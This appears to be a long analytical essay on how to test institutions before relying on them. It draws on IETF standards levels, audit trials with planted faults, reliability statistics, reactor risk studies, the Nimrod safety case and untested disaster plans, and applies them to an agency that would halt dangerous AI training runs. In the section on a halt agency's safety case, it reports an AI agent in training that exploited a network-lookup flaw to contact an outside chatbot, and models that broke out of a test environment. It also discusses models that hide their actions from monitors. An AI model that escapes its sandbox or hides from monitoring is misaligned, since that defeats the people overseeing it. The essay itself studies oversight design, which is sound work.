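The IETF publishes its specifications in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs). *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), better known as RFC 2026, set out three levels for them.

| Level in 1996 | What a specification needed | Minimum time at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed Standard | A stable text, settled design choices, significant community review and no known technical omissions; usually no implementation | Six months |
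| Draft Standard | At least two independent, interoperable implementations from different code bases, and enough successful operational experience | Four months, or until the next IETF meeting if later |
| Internet Standard | Significant implementation, successful operational experience and a general belief that it brings significant benefit | None |

The requirement for two implementations applied to every option and feature. Authors had to remove any feature that had not been demonstrated in two interoperable implementations before the specification could reach the second level. Under this IETF rule, each of the two incompatible options in OSI's transport standard would have needed two working implementations. Where a specification depended on patented technology, the two groups of implementers also had to obtain their licenses separately, which showed that outsiders could get one.

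The IETF's steering group, which approves standards, could ask for implementations even at the first level, Proposed Standard, if a specification affected the Internet's core protocols or might significantly affect its operation. It could also approve a useful specification with known omissions. Implementers were to treat Proposed Standards as immature, and Bradner recommended against using them anywhere sensitive to disruption.

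By 2011 the ladder was not working as its designers had intended. According to Housley, Crocker and Burger (2011), in *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels*, the "vast majority" of specifications became Proposed Standards and never advanced. Their document, RFC 6410, abolished the middle level. It also ended a requirement to review every stalled specification once a year. A Proposed Standard can now become an Internet Standard after six months if it meets four criteria:

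- At least two independent, interoperating implementations exist, with widespread deployment and successful operational experience.
- The specification has no known errors that would stop a new implementation from working with those already in use.
- It has no unused features that greatly increase the complexity of implementing it.
- If it requires patented or otherwise controlled technology, at least two implementers have separately and successfully gone through the licensing process.

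After this reform, the IETF still requires two independent implementations for the top level of standard, but it no longer asks for a formal report on interoperability because it accepts widespread use as proof. Huston's complaint that the reform dropped the formal requirement for running code is therefore too strong, though it has some merit in practice because few specifications are ever submitted for that level.

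A further revision, *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), combines RFC 2026 with its later amendments and keeps the two levels and the four criteria. According to the working group's July minutes (IETF, 2026), its members wanted to record current policy accurately and not to invent new procedures. One of the few substantive changes would let the steering group reclassify specifications left at the abolished middle level. The revision was still unpublished in September 2026. In July, its editors had listed the remaining steps as another draft, another call for comments from the working group, and a review by the responsible area director (Salz and Bradner, 2026, *2026bis update*).

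The revised text describes Proposed Standards as good enough to deploy on the Internet, whereas the earlier text warned that they were immature. The IETF first made this change in 2014, because people had been deploying Proposed Standards all along.

### Where specifications stop

In August 2021, Huston counted 4,832 documents on the standards track. Of these, 3,806 (79%) were Proposed Standards and only 122 (2.5%) were Internet Standards. Another 139 were still at the middle level, which had been abolished ten years earlier. Of the 122 Internet Standards, 47 dated from the 1980s or before, when the Internet was a research network. Only 26 dated from the decade after the 2011 reform, compared with 28 from the 2000s, so removing a level doesn't seem to have helped much.

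Huston thinks most participants probably see no practical difference between the two labels and so have no reason to do the extra work. Huston considers this a likelier explanation for the figures than a collapse in quality. Brian Carpenter takes a similar view in *Some Anachronisms and Gaps in IETF Standards Process Documents* (2026), which repeats an old observation that "The Internet runs on Proposed Standards" and suggests merging the levels. Carpenter argues that reviewers already examine Proposed Standards more strictly than the written rules require. Under this proposal, every draft would have to describe its existing implementations, and the steering group could then consider something like the four criteria before giving its only approval.

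The lesson for governance is that buyers and officials treat the first official label as final. If a standards body publishes an untested method for auditing AI models and calls it "proposed", procurement officers will probably write it into contracts anyway. A later level that requires stronger evidence gives little protection if people don't wait for it. The method has to be tested before it gets the first label that people will rely on, or that label has to expire.

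Some IETF working groups have tried to make implementation a test earlier in the process. At a 2021 meeting, a group on Internet routing security discussed requiring at least two implementations before sending a draft for approval. Another routing group already asked for implementation reports, though it did so unevenly. As Huston lays out the argument, requiring programs earlier adds cost and delay, and the market can show whether a specification is clear enough to build. But a specification that nobody can turn into interoperable programs is useless however many people approve it. Huston favors using running code in the review of each proposal and attaching notes on implementation experience to the published document.

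However, requiring implementations first can create a deadlock. Some makers of software for the domain name system, which translates names into network addresses, were tired of the growing number of features and refused to implement drafts until the IETF had published them as Proposed Standards. If their working group had required implementations before publication, each side would have been waiting for the other. AI companies could similarly put off building a shutdown capability until a law requires it. ARPA avoided this kind of deadlock in the 1980s by paying people to implement TCP/IP, and a government could likewise pay for trials of an audit method.

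Researchers could also evaluate the rule itself with little effort by comparing the IETF's working groups. Some groups ask for implementations early and others don't, so a researcher could compare the number of serious errors later found in their specifications. The groups handle different subjects, which would complicate the comparison, but it would still be better evidence than another account of OSI's failure.

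### The web consortium and ISO

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardizes the technology of web pages, requires evidence of implementation for its final label but leaves more to judgment and doesn't set a required number of implementations. Under its Process Document, a group whose specification becomes a Candidate Recommendation must say how it will demonstrate "adequate implementation experience", which makes it harder to settle later for whatever evidence turns up. The W3C considers whether programmers have implemented every feature, whether independent versions work together, whether anyone other than the specification's authors built them, and what difficulties they reported. The group can mark doubtful features as "at risk" and remove them later without repeating the stage.

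ISO's current rules, the ISO/IEC Directives, mainly measure agreement. A technical report only provides information. A technical specification covers work still under development, or subjects on which members don't yet agree but may later. A publicly available specification meets an urgent need with less consensus. To become a full international standard, a draft normally needs approval from two-thirds of the participating national members that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. None of these documents requires a working implementation, though a committee may well know of some.

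ISO has one useful rule that the IETF lacks. A publicly available specification lasts for at most six years, after which ISO must turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it. A similar time limit would prevent an AI audit method from staying provisional forever while people used it as if it were finished.

### What two working programs leave open

Two programs that exchange data correctly are strong evidence that a specification is coherent and buildable. Years of deployment add evidence that ordinary staff can operate it, and voluntary adoption suggests that users accept it. All of this is much weaker evidence that the specification is hard to evade or that it achieves its purpose.

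The original email protocol, for example, had no way of checking that senders were who they claimed to be. Mail programs from different makers have exchanged messages reliably for decades, but they also deliver forged messages from spammers. Testing whether two programs could exchange mail would not have revealed this problem, because the programmers on both sides wanted the exchange to succeed. A trial audit with a cooperative developer could fail to reveal flaws in the same way, because a developer subject to an audit law may want the auditor to miss something.

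Early implementations also don't show what happens at scale. Huston notes that nobody expected the Internet's main routing protocol to scale as far as it has, while attempts to scale up secure connections have repeatedly disappointed. Some specifications attract few users. The IETF's engineers rejected OSI's alternative and defined a new version of the Internet Protocol in 1996, but in 2013 it still carried only about 1% of Internet traffic. Surgeons, who evaluate new operations in stages, face a similar problem when a procedure moves beyond the hospitals that developed it.

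A more serious problem for applying this view to governance is that the IETF exempts its own governance from it. The IETF adopted Bradner's 1996 document, a set of rules for people, in one step. The document says that such rules "generally only make sense for full and immediate instantiation", and the 2026 revision keeps the exemption. The three-level ladder, itself a governance design, therefore never had to pass the kind of test it imposed on protocols. Fifteen years later, its critics found that hardly anyone was moving specifications up it. A few working groups could have tried the ladder first, but a trial of a year or two would have been too short to show how rarely specifications reached the top.

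### Two audit teams and one text

An audit regime can still copy much of the IETF's method. Where independent verification organizations check AI models, the central document is the standard they apply. That standard is a specification, and the auditors implement it. The IETF's requirements could carry over roughly as follows.

| IETF requirement | Possible equivalent for an audit regime |
|---|---|
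| Two implementations from different code bases | Two audit firms with separate staff, tools and training, using only the published standard |
| The programs work together | The firms reach the same finding on the same model, clause by clause |
| Two programs demonstrate every feature | Both firms apply every clause, and the regulator rewrites or removes any that they can't apply |
| Two separate uses of the licensing process | Both firms get access to the model through the ordinary procedure, without special help from the developer |
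| Widespread deployment and operational experience | A pilot in which certificates have real consequences |

Keeping the two teams independent would take care. If the people who wrote the standard trained both teams, the teams might agree because of the training, whereas later auditors would have only the text. Two firms could also use the same off-the-shelf test and miss the same problems.

Agreement alone isn't enough, either. Suppose two careless firms each pass 90% of models, more or less at random. They will both pass 81% of models and both fail 1%, so they will agree on 82% without having examined any of them properly. A regulator who looked only at the rate of agreement might conclude that the firms' assessments were reliable.

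The organizers can fix this by planting faults in some of the models without telling the auditors. The two careless firms would still agree 82% of the time, but each would pass about nine in ten of the faulty models. The organizers should include sound models as well, since a firm that fails everything would also catch every fault. They could then hire engineers who know the standard well to disguise some of the faults. That would give the regulator some evidence on evasion, which two cooperating programs can't provide, though hired engineers will have less at stake than a company with a product to sell.

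Planting faults also makes it practical to collect enough cases to put a limit on a firm's miss rate. If a firm catches ten out of ten independent faults, its miss rate for faults of that kind is below about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level (0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05). Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 catches in a row, the same number as for the halt scheme, but the organizers of an audit trial can plant 59 faults whenever they choose.

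The trial could show fairly quickly which clauses two competent firms read differently. The regulator could then follow Bradner's rule for untested features and remove those clauses until someone has made them work. The trial would provide little evidence about dangers that nobody knows how to plant, and a pilot would still be needed to find out whether audits make developers more careful.

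## The case for accepting a safety argument when testing is impossible

Nobody can arrange 59 reactor meltdowns to see how often the safety systems stop them, the way the organizers of an audit trial can plant 59 faults. Nuclear engineers, like others whose work could kill many people in one accident, have therefore had to judge designs before anyone had experience with them. They argue that waiting for experience would mean waiting for the disaster, and that refusing to build anything also has drawbacks. Someone has to decide based on an argument, so whoever makes that argument should write it down in enough detail for others to challenge it.

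At first the engineers relied on distance instead. *WASH-1400*, Bartel's (2016) history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a committee under the physicist Edward Teller that wanted an empty zone around every reactor. The zone's radius in miles was one-hundredth of the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts, so a 250,000-kilowatt reactor at Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington state, needed five miles. The committee justified the rule by citing its own ignorance. The zones soon extended beyond even Hanford's boundaries. The committee then asked General Electric (GE), which ran the site, for "foolproof" safety devices. GE never found any such devices, but the government still wanted the plutonium that Hanford produced.

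People in AI now cite the nuclear industry as a model. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. The nuclear industry's methods for judging untested designs are worth copying in part, but its best-known attempt to quantify safety went badly at first.

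### What a run of successes can prove

Suppose an institution fails on a fraction *p* of occasions, and each occasion is independent of the others. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

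| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Shortcut, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Five rehearsals of a halt order without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 45%. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, an agency would need about 3,000 such rehearsals, or one every working day for twelve years. If one rehearsal failed, the agency would need about 4,700 in total.

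The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real conditions. For institutions, both this assumption and independence are doubtful. The same officials take part in repeated exercises, learn the script, and know that no company will lose a billion dollars if they give the order. Suppose an agency runs 60 clean exercises with six duty teams, ten exercises each, and success depends entirely on which team is on duty. Sixty independent trials would exclude failure rates above about 5%, but these 60 contain only six independent results, so they exclude only rates above about 39%. Even that bound would no longer apply if half the staff then left.

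Computer scientists ran into the same limit with aircraft software. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that the most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) says that requirements like this prompted the original paper.

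Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t₀* hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*). A thousand hours without failure therefore justify only even odds of another thousand. For even odds of a billion hours, the observer would have to watch for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. An observer who can test for only a thousand hours, and wants even odds of a million, must essentially believe the program is that reliable before the test begins.

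Fixing faults as they appear also becomes less and less productive, because the common faults show up early and the rare ones remain. During testing of one command and control system, the total running time increased almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. An institution can have rare faults too, such as a halt procedure that fails only when the Secretary's post is vacant and the company is bankrupt.

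Indirect evidence provides limited support. If a design method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the estimated chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a team's first five institutions all worked, the estimate for its sixth is 6/7, or about 86%, assuming the sixth resembles the others. Using separate teams only partly solves the problem, because programs that different teams write independently tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Having two versions therefore improves reliability by much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest. Two audit firms could likewise miss the same fault even if they used different tests. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good track record with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

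They concluded that no method existed for demonstrating such extreme reliability in complex software. Regulators had to make decisions anyway. *Design for Validation* recounts that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, an airliner that depends on its flight software, although its head of avionics admitted that the authority couldn't fully verify the software. A regulator in that position is accepting an argument that the system is safe, whether or not anyone has written it down.

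### Adding up the ways a reactor can fail

Whole-system tests couldn't give engineers the confidence they wanted, so they hoped to get it by studying parts such as pumps and valves, which fail often enough for the failures to be counted. In 1953 GE's head of statistics at Hanford proposed treating a disaster as the end of a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes. Engineers could study each link separately and then combine the results. Eight months later GE found that it couldn't get realistic figures. According to Bartel, GE's staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and its statisticians and reactor engineers didn't know each other's fields.

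In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, hired a contractor to make another estimate of the risk of a catastrophic reactor accident. The contractor put the chance between 1 in 10⁸ and 1 in 10¹⁶ per reactor per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would typically run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The AEC sensibly distrusted the estimate and blamed common-cause failures, in which one mistake disables several devices meant to back each other up. For example, two pumps that each fail one time in 100 will both fail one time in 10,000 if they are independent. If a maintenance error also disables both pumps one time in 1,000, the chance that both fail is about eleven times as high.

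The AEC made a much larger attempt in 1972, after Senator Mike Gravel demanded to see an alarming accident study the agency had refused to publish. It recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen expected more powerful computers, better methods and growing operating data to make a meaningful estimate possible. He also warned the AEC that the data might not allow much accuracy. More than 50 people worked on the study for three years. The NRC, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, published it in October 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400.

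The Reactor Safety Study was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant. This method identifies what can go wrong and estimates how likely it is and what the consequences would be. One of the two kinds of diagram it uses, the event tree, starts with a mishap and branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in ten years, its backup generators then fail one time in 1,000, and in one of ten such cases nobody restores power before the core overheats. Multiplying along the branch gives one damaged core in 100,000 years.

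A fault tree supplies the probabilities at the branches. It starts with a failure, such as "no power from the backup generators", and works backward to its possible causes. If any one of several rare causes would be enough to produce the failure, the analyst adds their probabilities. If several causes must occur together, the analyst checks for a common cause before multiplying their probabilities.

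Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. With a hundred reactors operating, it expected an accident that killed 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, roughly as often as a meteorite would kill that many. When Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the AEC, presented early results to Congress in 1974, she compared the odds of a major accident to those of drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Critics objected that anyone can calculate poker odds exactly, while the reactor estimates were very uncertain.

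### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

In 1977 Representative Morris Udall complained to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that Rasmussen's reactor safety study had given a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC appointed seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. In September 1978 they strongly endorsed the study's method. They thought the study had made reactor safety more rational and had correctly traced many ways an accident could unfold. But they also found that Rasmussen's team had considerably understated its uncertainties and that the executive summary claimed far more than the analysis could support. The team had studied only two reactors and had not dealt properly with fires, earthquakes and human error. It had also made optimistic assumptions about evacuation, the issue that later kept the Shoreham plant in New York from opening.

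Lewis told the commissioners early in 1979 that the study's uncertainties were too large for it to support any useful statement about the safety of civilian reactors. That January the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and called its own peer review inadequate. It also accepted that nobody should use the study's absolute figures uncritically. Newspapers reported that the agency had disowned its safety study.

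Two months later, on March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A pump in the secondary cooling system failed, and an unauthorized maintenance procedure had disabled the backup pumps. A relief valve then stuck open, letting coolant escape, but the control panel indicated that it was closed. Operators didn't realize what was happening and turned off the main coolant pumps. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the discredited study was "rescued by a major reactor accident."

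The Three Mile Island accident supported the study's list of dangers. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks mattered more, and the accident was a small leak. The Lewis panel had singled out small leaks and human error as subjects that regulators had not researched enough. The accident also released little radiation, which fitted the study's estimate that accidents would be more frequent than people thought but usually less harmful.

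The accident gave less support to the study's estimate that a core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years. American power reactors had by then run for roughly 500 reactor-years, so if the estimate was right, the chance of seeing a melted core that early was about 2.5%. One accident can't refute such an estimate, but it does support the Lewis panel's view that the real uncertainty was wider. Forty years later, however, Robert Budnitz, who served on the panel, judged the frequencies "more or less right."

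Rasmussen's team had also identified a complete loss of power as a serious danger. The NRC didn't issue a rule on it until 1988, so identifying the danger through analysis did not lead to quick action.

A halt scheme could use the trees but would have few numbers to put in them. The Lewis panel limited its praise for the calculations to sequences "for which a data base exists", and nobody has a failure rate for a duty officer who has never received a report. An agency could ask experts to guess, but a calculation that multiplies six guesses may look as authoritative as one based on failure data from thousands of pumps. It would be better to publish the tree and leave the unknown probabilities blank.

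### A safety case for stopping a training run

A safety case can accommodate those blanks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organized, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. If the claim is that a gas tank will not burst in normal use, the evidence may be a test certificate. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, perhaps because the test used twice the normal pressure. The context defines normal use. A rebuttal is a reason the argument might fail, for example that the inspectors tested a new tank and this one has had ten years to rust. Whoever makes the safety case must then answer the rebuttal or weaken the claim.

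Several researchers want AI companies to use safety cases too. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Safety Cases* that the method could help companies demonstrate safety to decision-makers, though they list open questions about how to do this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments consider using safety cases to check compliance with future regulation.

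The method can also apply to the body that is supposed to step in when a company's safeguards fail. Suppose a government sets up an agency to halt dangerous AI training runs. The agency's top claim is that it will stop such a run before the model causes serious harm outside the company. The context is limited to the largest runs by domestic companies on computers they control. The argument is that the agency will succeed if six things all happen.

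Some evidence comes from an incident at OpenAI on September 20, 2026, when an AI agent in training exploited a flaw in the system that looks up network addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company stopped the job only after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the company's safeguards. OpenAI has described a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

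| What must happen | Present support | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The company's monitors notice the danger | Detection within 15 minutes in the September incident | Evidence, from one incident |
| The company tells the agency at once | A reporting duty on paper | Assumption |
| Officials can tell a real danger from a false alarm | None | Assumption |
| Officials give the order in time | None | Assumption |
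| The computers stop | OpenAI's account of its 35-second system | Evidence, from one company |
| Nobody continues the run from a saved copy | None | Assumption |

Only two of the six rest on evidence, and each has a rebuttal. The monitors flagged an agent that used the network in a detectable way, but a model that hid its actions better might not have set off an alert. The 35-second figure describes one company's system, and another company might have nothing similar. The figure also covers the easy part of the job, since most of the two and a half hours in September passed after people had started checking, and those people worked for the company and knew its systems.

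There is also evidence against the second item. Two employees warned OpenAI executives about weak security months before the company's models broke out of a test environment in July, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that testing had to move quickly for the models to come out on time. A company that doesn't act on its own staff's warnings may be slow to pass them to a regulator.

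Because all six things must happen, moderate confidence in each gives little confidence in the whole. If each had a 90% chance and they were independent, the agency would succeed only 53% of the time. The agency could test the assumptions about its own officials by holding rehearsals, as test-ban inspectors do with mock inspections, although five clean rehearsals would still leave the 45% bound. Rehearsals would do little for the last item, which would require control over copies of the model that might be on computers outside the country.

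### The Nimrod

A safety case can also hide assumptions. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in midair, probably because fuel escaped and ignited on a hot-air duct. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the Nimrod fleet's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with the defense company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

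The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. His *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger, which came from design changes made decades earlier. The people responsible had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left over 40% of the hazards open and over 30% unclassified. The ministry's team accepted the work, and QinetiQ supported it without checking it properly.

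Thirty years of flying was evidence of safety, but much weaker evidence than it seemed. Thirty years without a fire of this kind in the fleet rules out only rates above about one fire every ten years, by the same arithmetic as for rehearsals. The safety case was supposed to cover the rarer dangers, but the people who wrote it used the flying record as a reason not to look for them.

Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would start by looking for danger, whereas all three organizations had expected the Nimrod to pass. He wanted the cases to be short, easy to read and in proportion to the risks, and he wanted the people who operated the equipment to do more of the work instead of leaving it to contractors. He also recommended an independent regulator for military flying, which the ministry set up in 2010. The regulator was probably the more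 important change, because a contractor can write a bad risk case as easily as a bad safety case.

A ministry that has spent two years getting a halt agency through parliament will expect the agency's safety case to be accepted. The ministry should therefore not be the only author of that case, and someone outside the ministry should have the power to reject it.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has begun to use the method for its own training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". The company concedes that matching the rigor of aviation or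 nuclear power will be hard, because AI models behave in new ways at each level of capability. By November 18, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

The September guidelines include several protections against what went wrong with the Nimrod. According to 卜, in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague who did not write the safety case must look for flaws in it, estimate the risk separately, and write a dissent. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the claims. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole,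 the company must start a plan to pause every affected run.

The written dissent is probably the best of these ideas, because it gives someone the job of finding rebuttals. But the dissenter works for the same company as the training team, and so do the leaders with vetoes. The Lewis panel worked outside the NRC, took a year, and made public criticisms that embarrassed the agency. A colleague who has a few days before a scheduled run is in a much weaker position. OpenAI could show how well the system works by publishing a completed safety case along with the dissent and the training team's reply, with security details removed. Outsiders could then see whether the dissenter found anything serious and whether the team changed its plans. Publishing the number of vetoes would help too, though a low number could mean that the runs were safe or that nobody wanted to stop one.

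Two of OpenAI's other measures simplify the safety argument by each removing an assumption. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, so the safety case no longer has to show that someone will always be reading the alerts. Frontier research models also stop producing output if the company's central control system becomes unavailable. *Design for Validation* recommends this approach for aircraft computers, advising engineers to avoid designs whose reliability depends directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately.

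A halt agency could do the same by making permission to train expire every day unless an official renewed it. The safety case would no longer depend on officials giving a stop order in time, though it would still need to include evidence that they wouldn't renew permission out of habit. This design would also cause more mistaken halts. A government shutdown that sent the officials home would stop every large training run in the country, and companies would soon ask for automatic renewal.

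## The case that untested plans mostly reassure

A government that sets up a halt agency, with or without a good safety case, can tell voters that it has a plan for dangerous AI. For some dangers, reassurance may be most of what a plan provides. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University, studied organizations that had to plan for things they had never done, such as evacuating Long Island after a nuclear meltdown. He called their plans "fantasy documents". Managers present them as promises they can keep, and the public takes them as a sign that experts are in charge, but nobody has the experience to know whether the promises are realistic.

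One of Clarke's examples is the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which listed who would succeed whom as people died and how the mail would travel. In the early 1980s members of Congress asked who among the survivors would be writing letters or paying bills. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book for a management journal, thought its main contribution was to explain how such plans come to look reasonable. Managers compare the unfamiliar disaster to a familiar one, which makes a danger that nobody can estimate look like an ordinary, acceptable risk. Electric utilities, for example, routinely restore power after storms, so they based their plans for nuclear accidents on plans that had worked for natural disasters.

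Regulators, courts, local governments and protest groups all help to shape these plans as they argue with the company, so Clarke doesn't think managers invent them on their own to fool everyone else.

### Alyeska's plan for an oil spill

On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. At least five official plans covered a spill there. The most relevant one belonged to Alyeska, which was responsible for the immediate response and was owned by the seven oil companies that ran the Alaska pipeline. In *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, Clarke (1989) compared Alyeska's plan with what happened.

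The plan was 248 pages long, and about two-thirds of it consisted of maps and lists of equipment. It included two scenarios, for spills of 4,000 and 200,000 barrels. Alyeska added the larger one because state regulators insisted. It gave that scenario two pages and began by calling such a spill highly unlikely. In both scenarios the seas were low, the visibility was good, communications never failed and every agency knew its job. The wind was even lighter for the large spill than for the small one. The plan projected that crews would recover half of the 200,000 barrels at sea and another 15% from the shore, and that only 5% would remain in the environment.

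Clarke later wrote in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* (University of Chicago Press) that recovering even 20% of a spill would count as a success, and that nobody had ever recovered that much on open water.

For the first two days the sea was about as calm as Alyeska had assumed, so this was a fair test of the plan. Crews were supposed to have booms (floating barriers) and skimmers at the ship within five hours. But Alyeska had taken its only suitable barge out of service and unloaded the boom, and reloading the barge caused a ten-hour delay. Crews didn't get a boom around the ship until at least 35 hours after it ran aground. On the third day, winds of 70 miles an hour stopped the work.

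Clarke rejected the view, held by some people in Alaska, that the plan was basically sound and the responders had carried it out badly. The figures for dispersant, the chemical that breaks up oil, support him. Responders had 4,000 gallons and needed nearly 500,000. Better management on the night could not have made up for having less than 1% of the necessary supply, and anyone who compared the two numbers beforehand would have found the problem.

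State regulators had approved the plan anyway. A Coast Guard admiral's first reaction to the news was "That's impossible", because "we have the perfect system." Alyeska had been confident enough in the early 1980s to give its specialist spill team other duties. Clarke suspects that twelve years without a catastrophe had encouraged everyone to relax. But by the arithmetic used for the Nimrod aircraft, twelve years without such a spill rule out only rates above about one every four years.

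The fishers of nearby Cordova, who had no official role, did better in one place, the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay. When neither Exxon nor the state would protect it, they pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan, and kept the oil out.

### Signs of a fantasy document

Clarke gives no formal test for telling a fantasy document from a working plan, but his criticisms suggest some questions that an assessor can ask before a disaster:

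- Has anyone ever done what the planners promise, at anything like the same scale?
- Did the planners take a method that works for small cases and apply it to a large one without much change? Clarke thinks the oil industry did this with spills.
- Do the scenarios include bad weather, missing staff and agencies that disagree?
- Has anyone tried out the people and equipment under realistic conditions? Regulators in Alaska had not required it.

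An untested plan could do well on the first three, so Clarke's argument is strongest against plans that are unrealistic as well as untested. An assessor can often detect unrealistic plans on paper.

The halt scheme does badly on the second question. Anthropic's cooperative withdrawal of two models in June 2026 resembles the 4,000-barrel spill. A plan that relied on the same method for a model that hides its actions and has copies on other people's computers would repeat Alyeska's mistake. The department could write a harder scenario in which the duty officer started last week, the company's monitors miss the first six hours and its lawyers dispute the order.

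In *A plan for (certain) failure*, Brown and Eriksson accept that plans exist partly to comfort people and always will, so they recommend making them useful as well. For example, a plan can include guidance for when the organization itself has partly failed.

### The evacuation plan for Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) needed an emergency plan for the area around its new nuclear plant at Shoreham, New York. Suffolk County decided in February 1983 not to take part, according to a LILCO filing with the NRC. Local officials had concluded that conditions on Long Island made effective planning impossible. LILCO wrote its own plan. GAO's *Unique Features of Shoreham Nuclear Plant Emergency Planning* explains that Congress had allowed the NRC to consider a utility's plan where state and local governments offered none.

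The plan rested on large assumptions. Moving hundreds of thousands of people off a crowded island takes a long time even if they stay calm and cooperate. Emergency workers might also leave their posts to take care of their families. In submissions to the NRC, the plan's opponents raised the more basic problem that LILCO, a private company, had no legal authority to carry it out.

LILCO scheduled an exercise for February 13, 1986. Suffolk County had made it a crime to take part, without the county legislature's approval, in a test that simulated county officials' roles. A federal court struck down that law three days before the exercise, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Long Island Lighting Co. v. County of Suffolk* (1986). Federal employees were to play the missing state and county officials. The exercise could therefore test whether LILCO's staff knew their jobs, but not whether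 the real officials would help or whether residents would follow a power company's instructions.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency gave no overall verdict on the plan because LILCO's authority was in dispute. In the hearings that followed, the licensing board of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ruled against LILCO twice. In December 1987 it ruled that the exercise had covered too little to meet NRC requirements, according to a later NRC appeal decision. It then ruled that the exercise had revealed fundamental flaws in the plan, which was a separate question under NRC rules. LILCO appealed both rulings with the support of the NRC's own staff.

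The NRC granted Shoreham a full-power license in April 1989. By then LILCO had agreed with New York State to close the plant, and it never operated commercially.

Clarke and Perrow used the case in 1996 to argue that organizations write plans to justify increasingly complex systems to themselves and others. They think such plans are often wildly unrealistic because they are based on little or no experience, and that this helps explain why organizations learn so little from running dangerous technology. Perrow was not a neutral observer, since he worked in 1986 as a consultant and witness for Suffolk County in its campaign against the plant (*Charles Perrow CV*).

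Shoreham is weaker evidence for Clarke than the Exxon Valdez spill, because nobody ever had to evacuate. The county also helped make the plan unrealistic by refusing to take part, and the same plan might have been passable if the county police had supported it. Shoreham is better evidence for holding exercises, since even one too narrow to satisfy the rules gave the licensing board grounds to rule against the plan.

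### How to turn a bank's creditors into its owners

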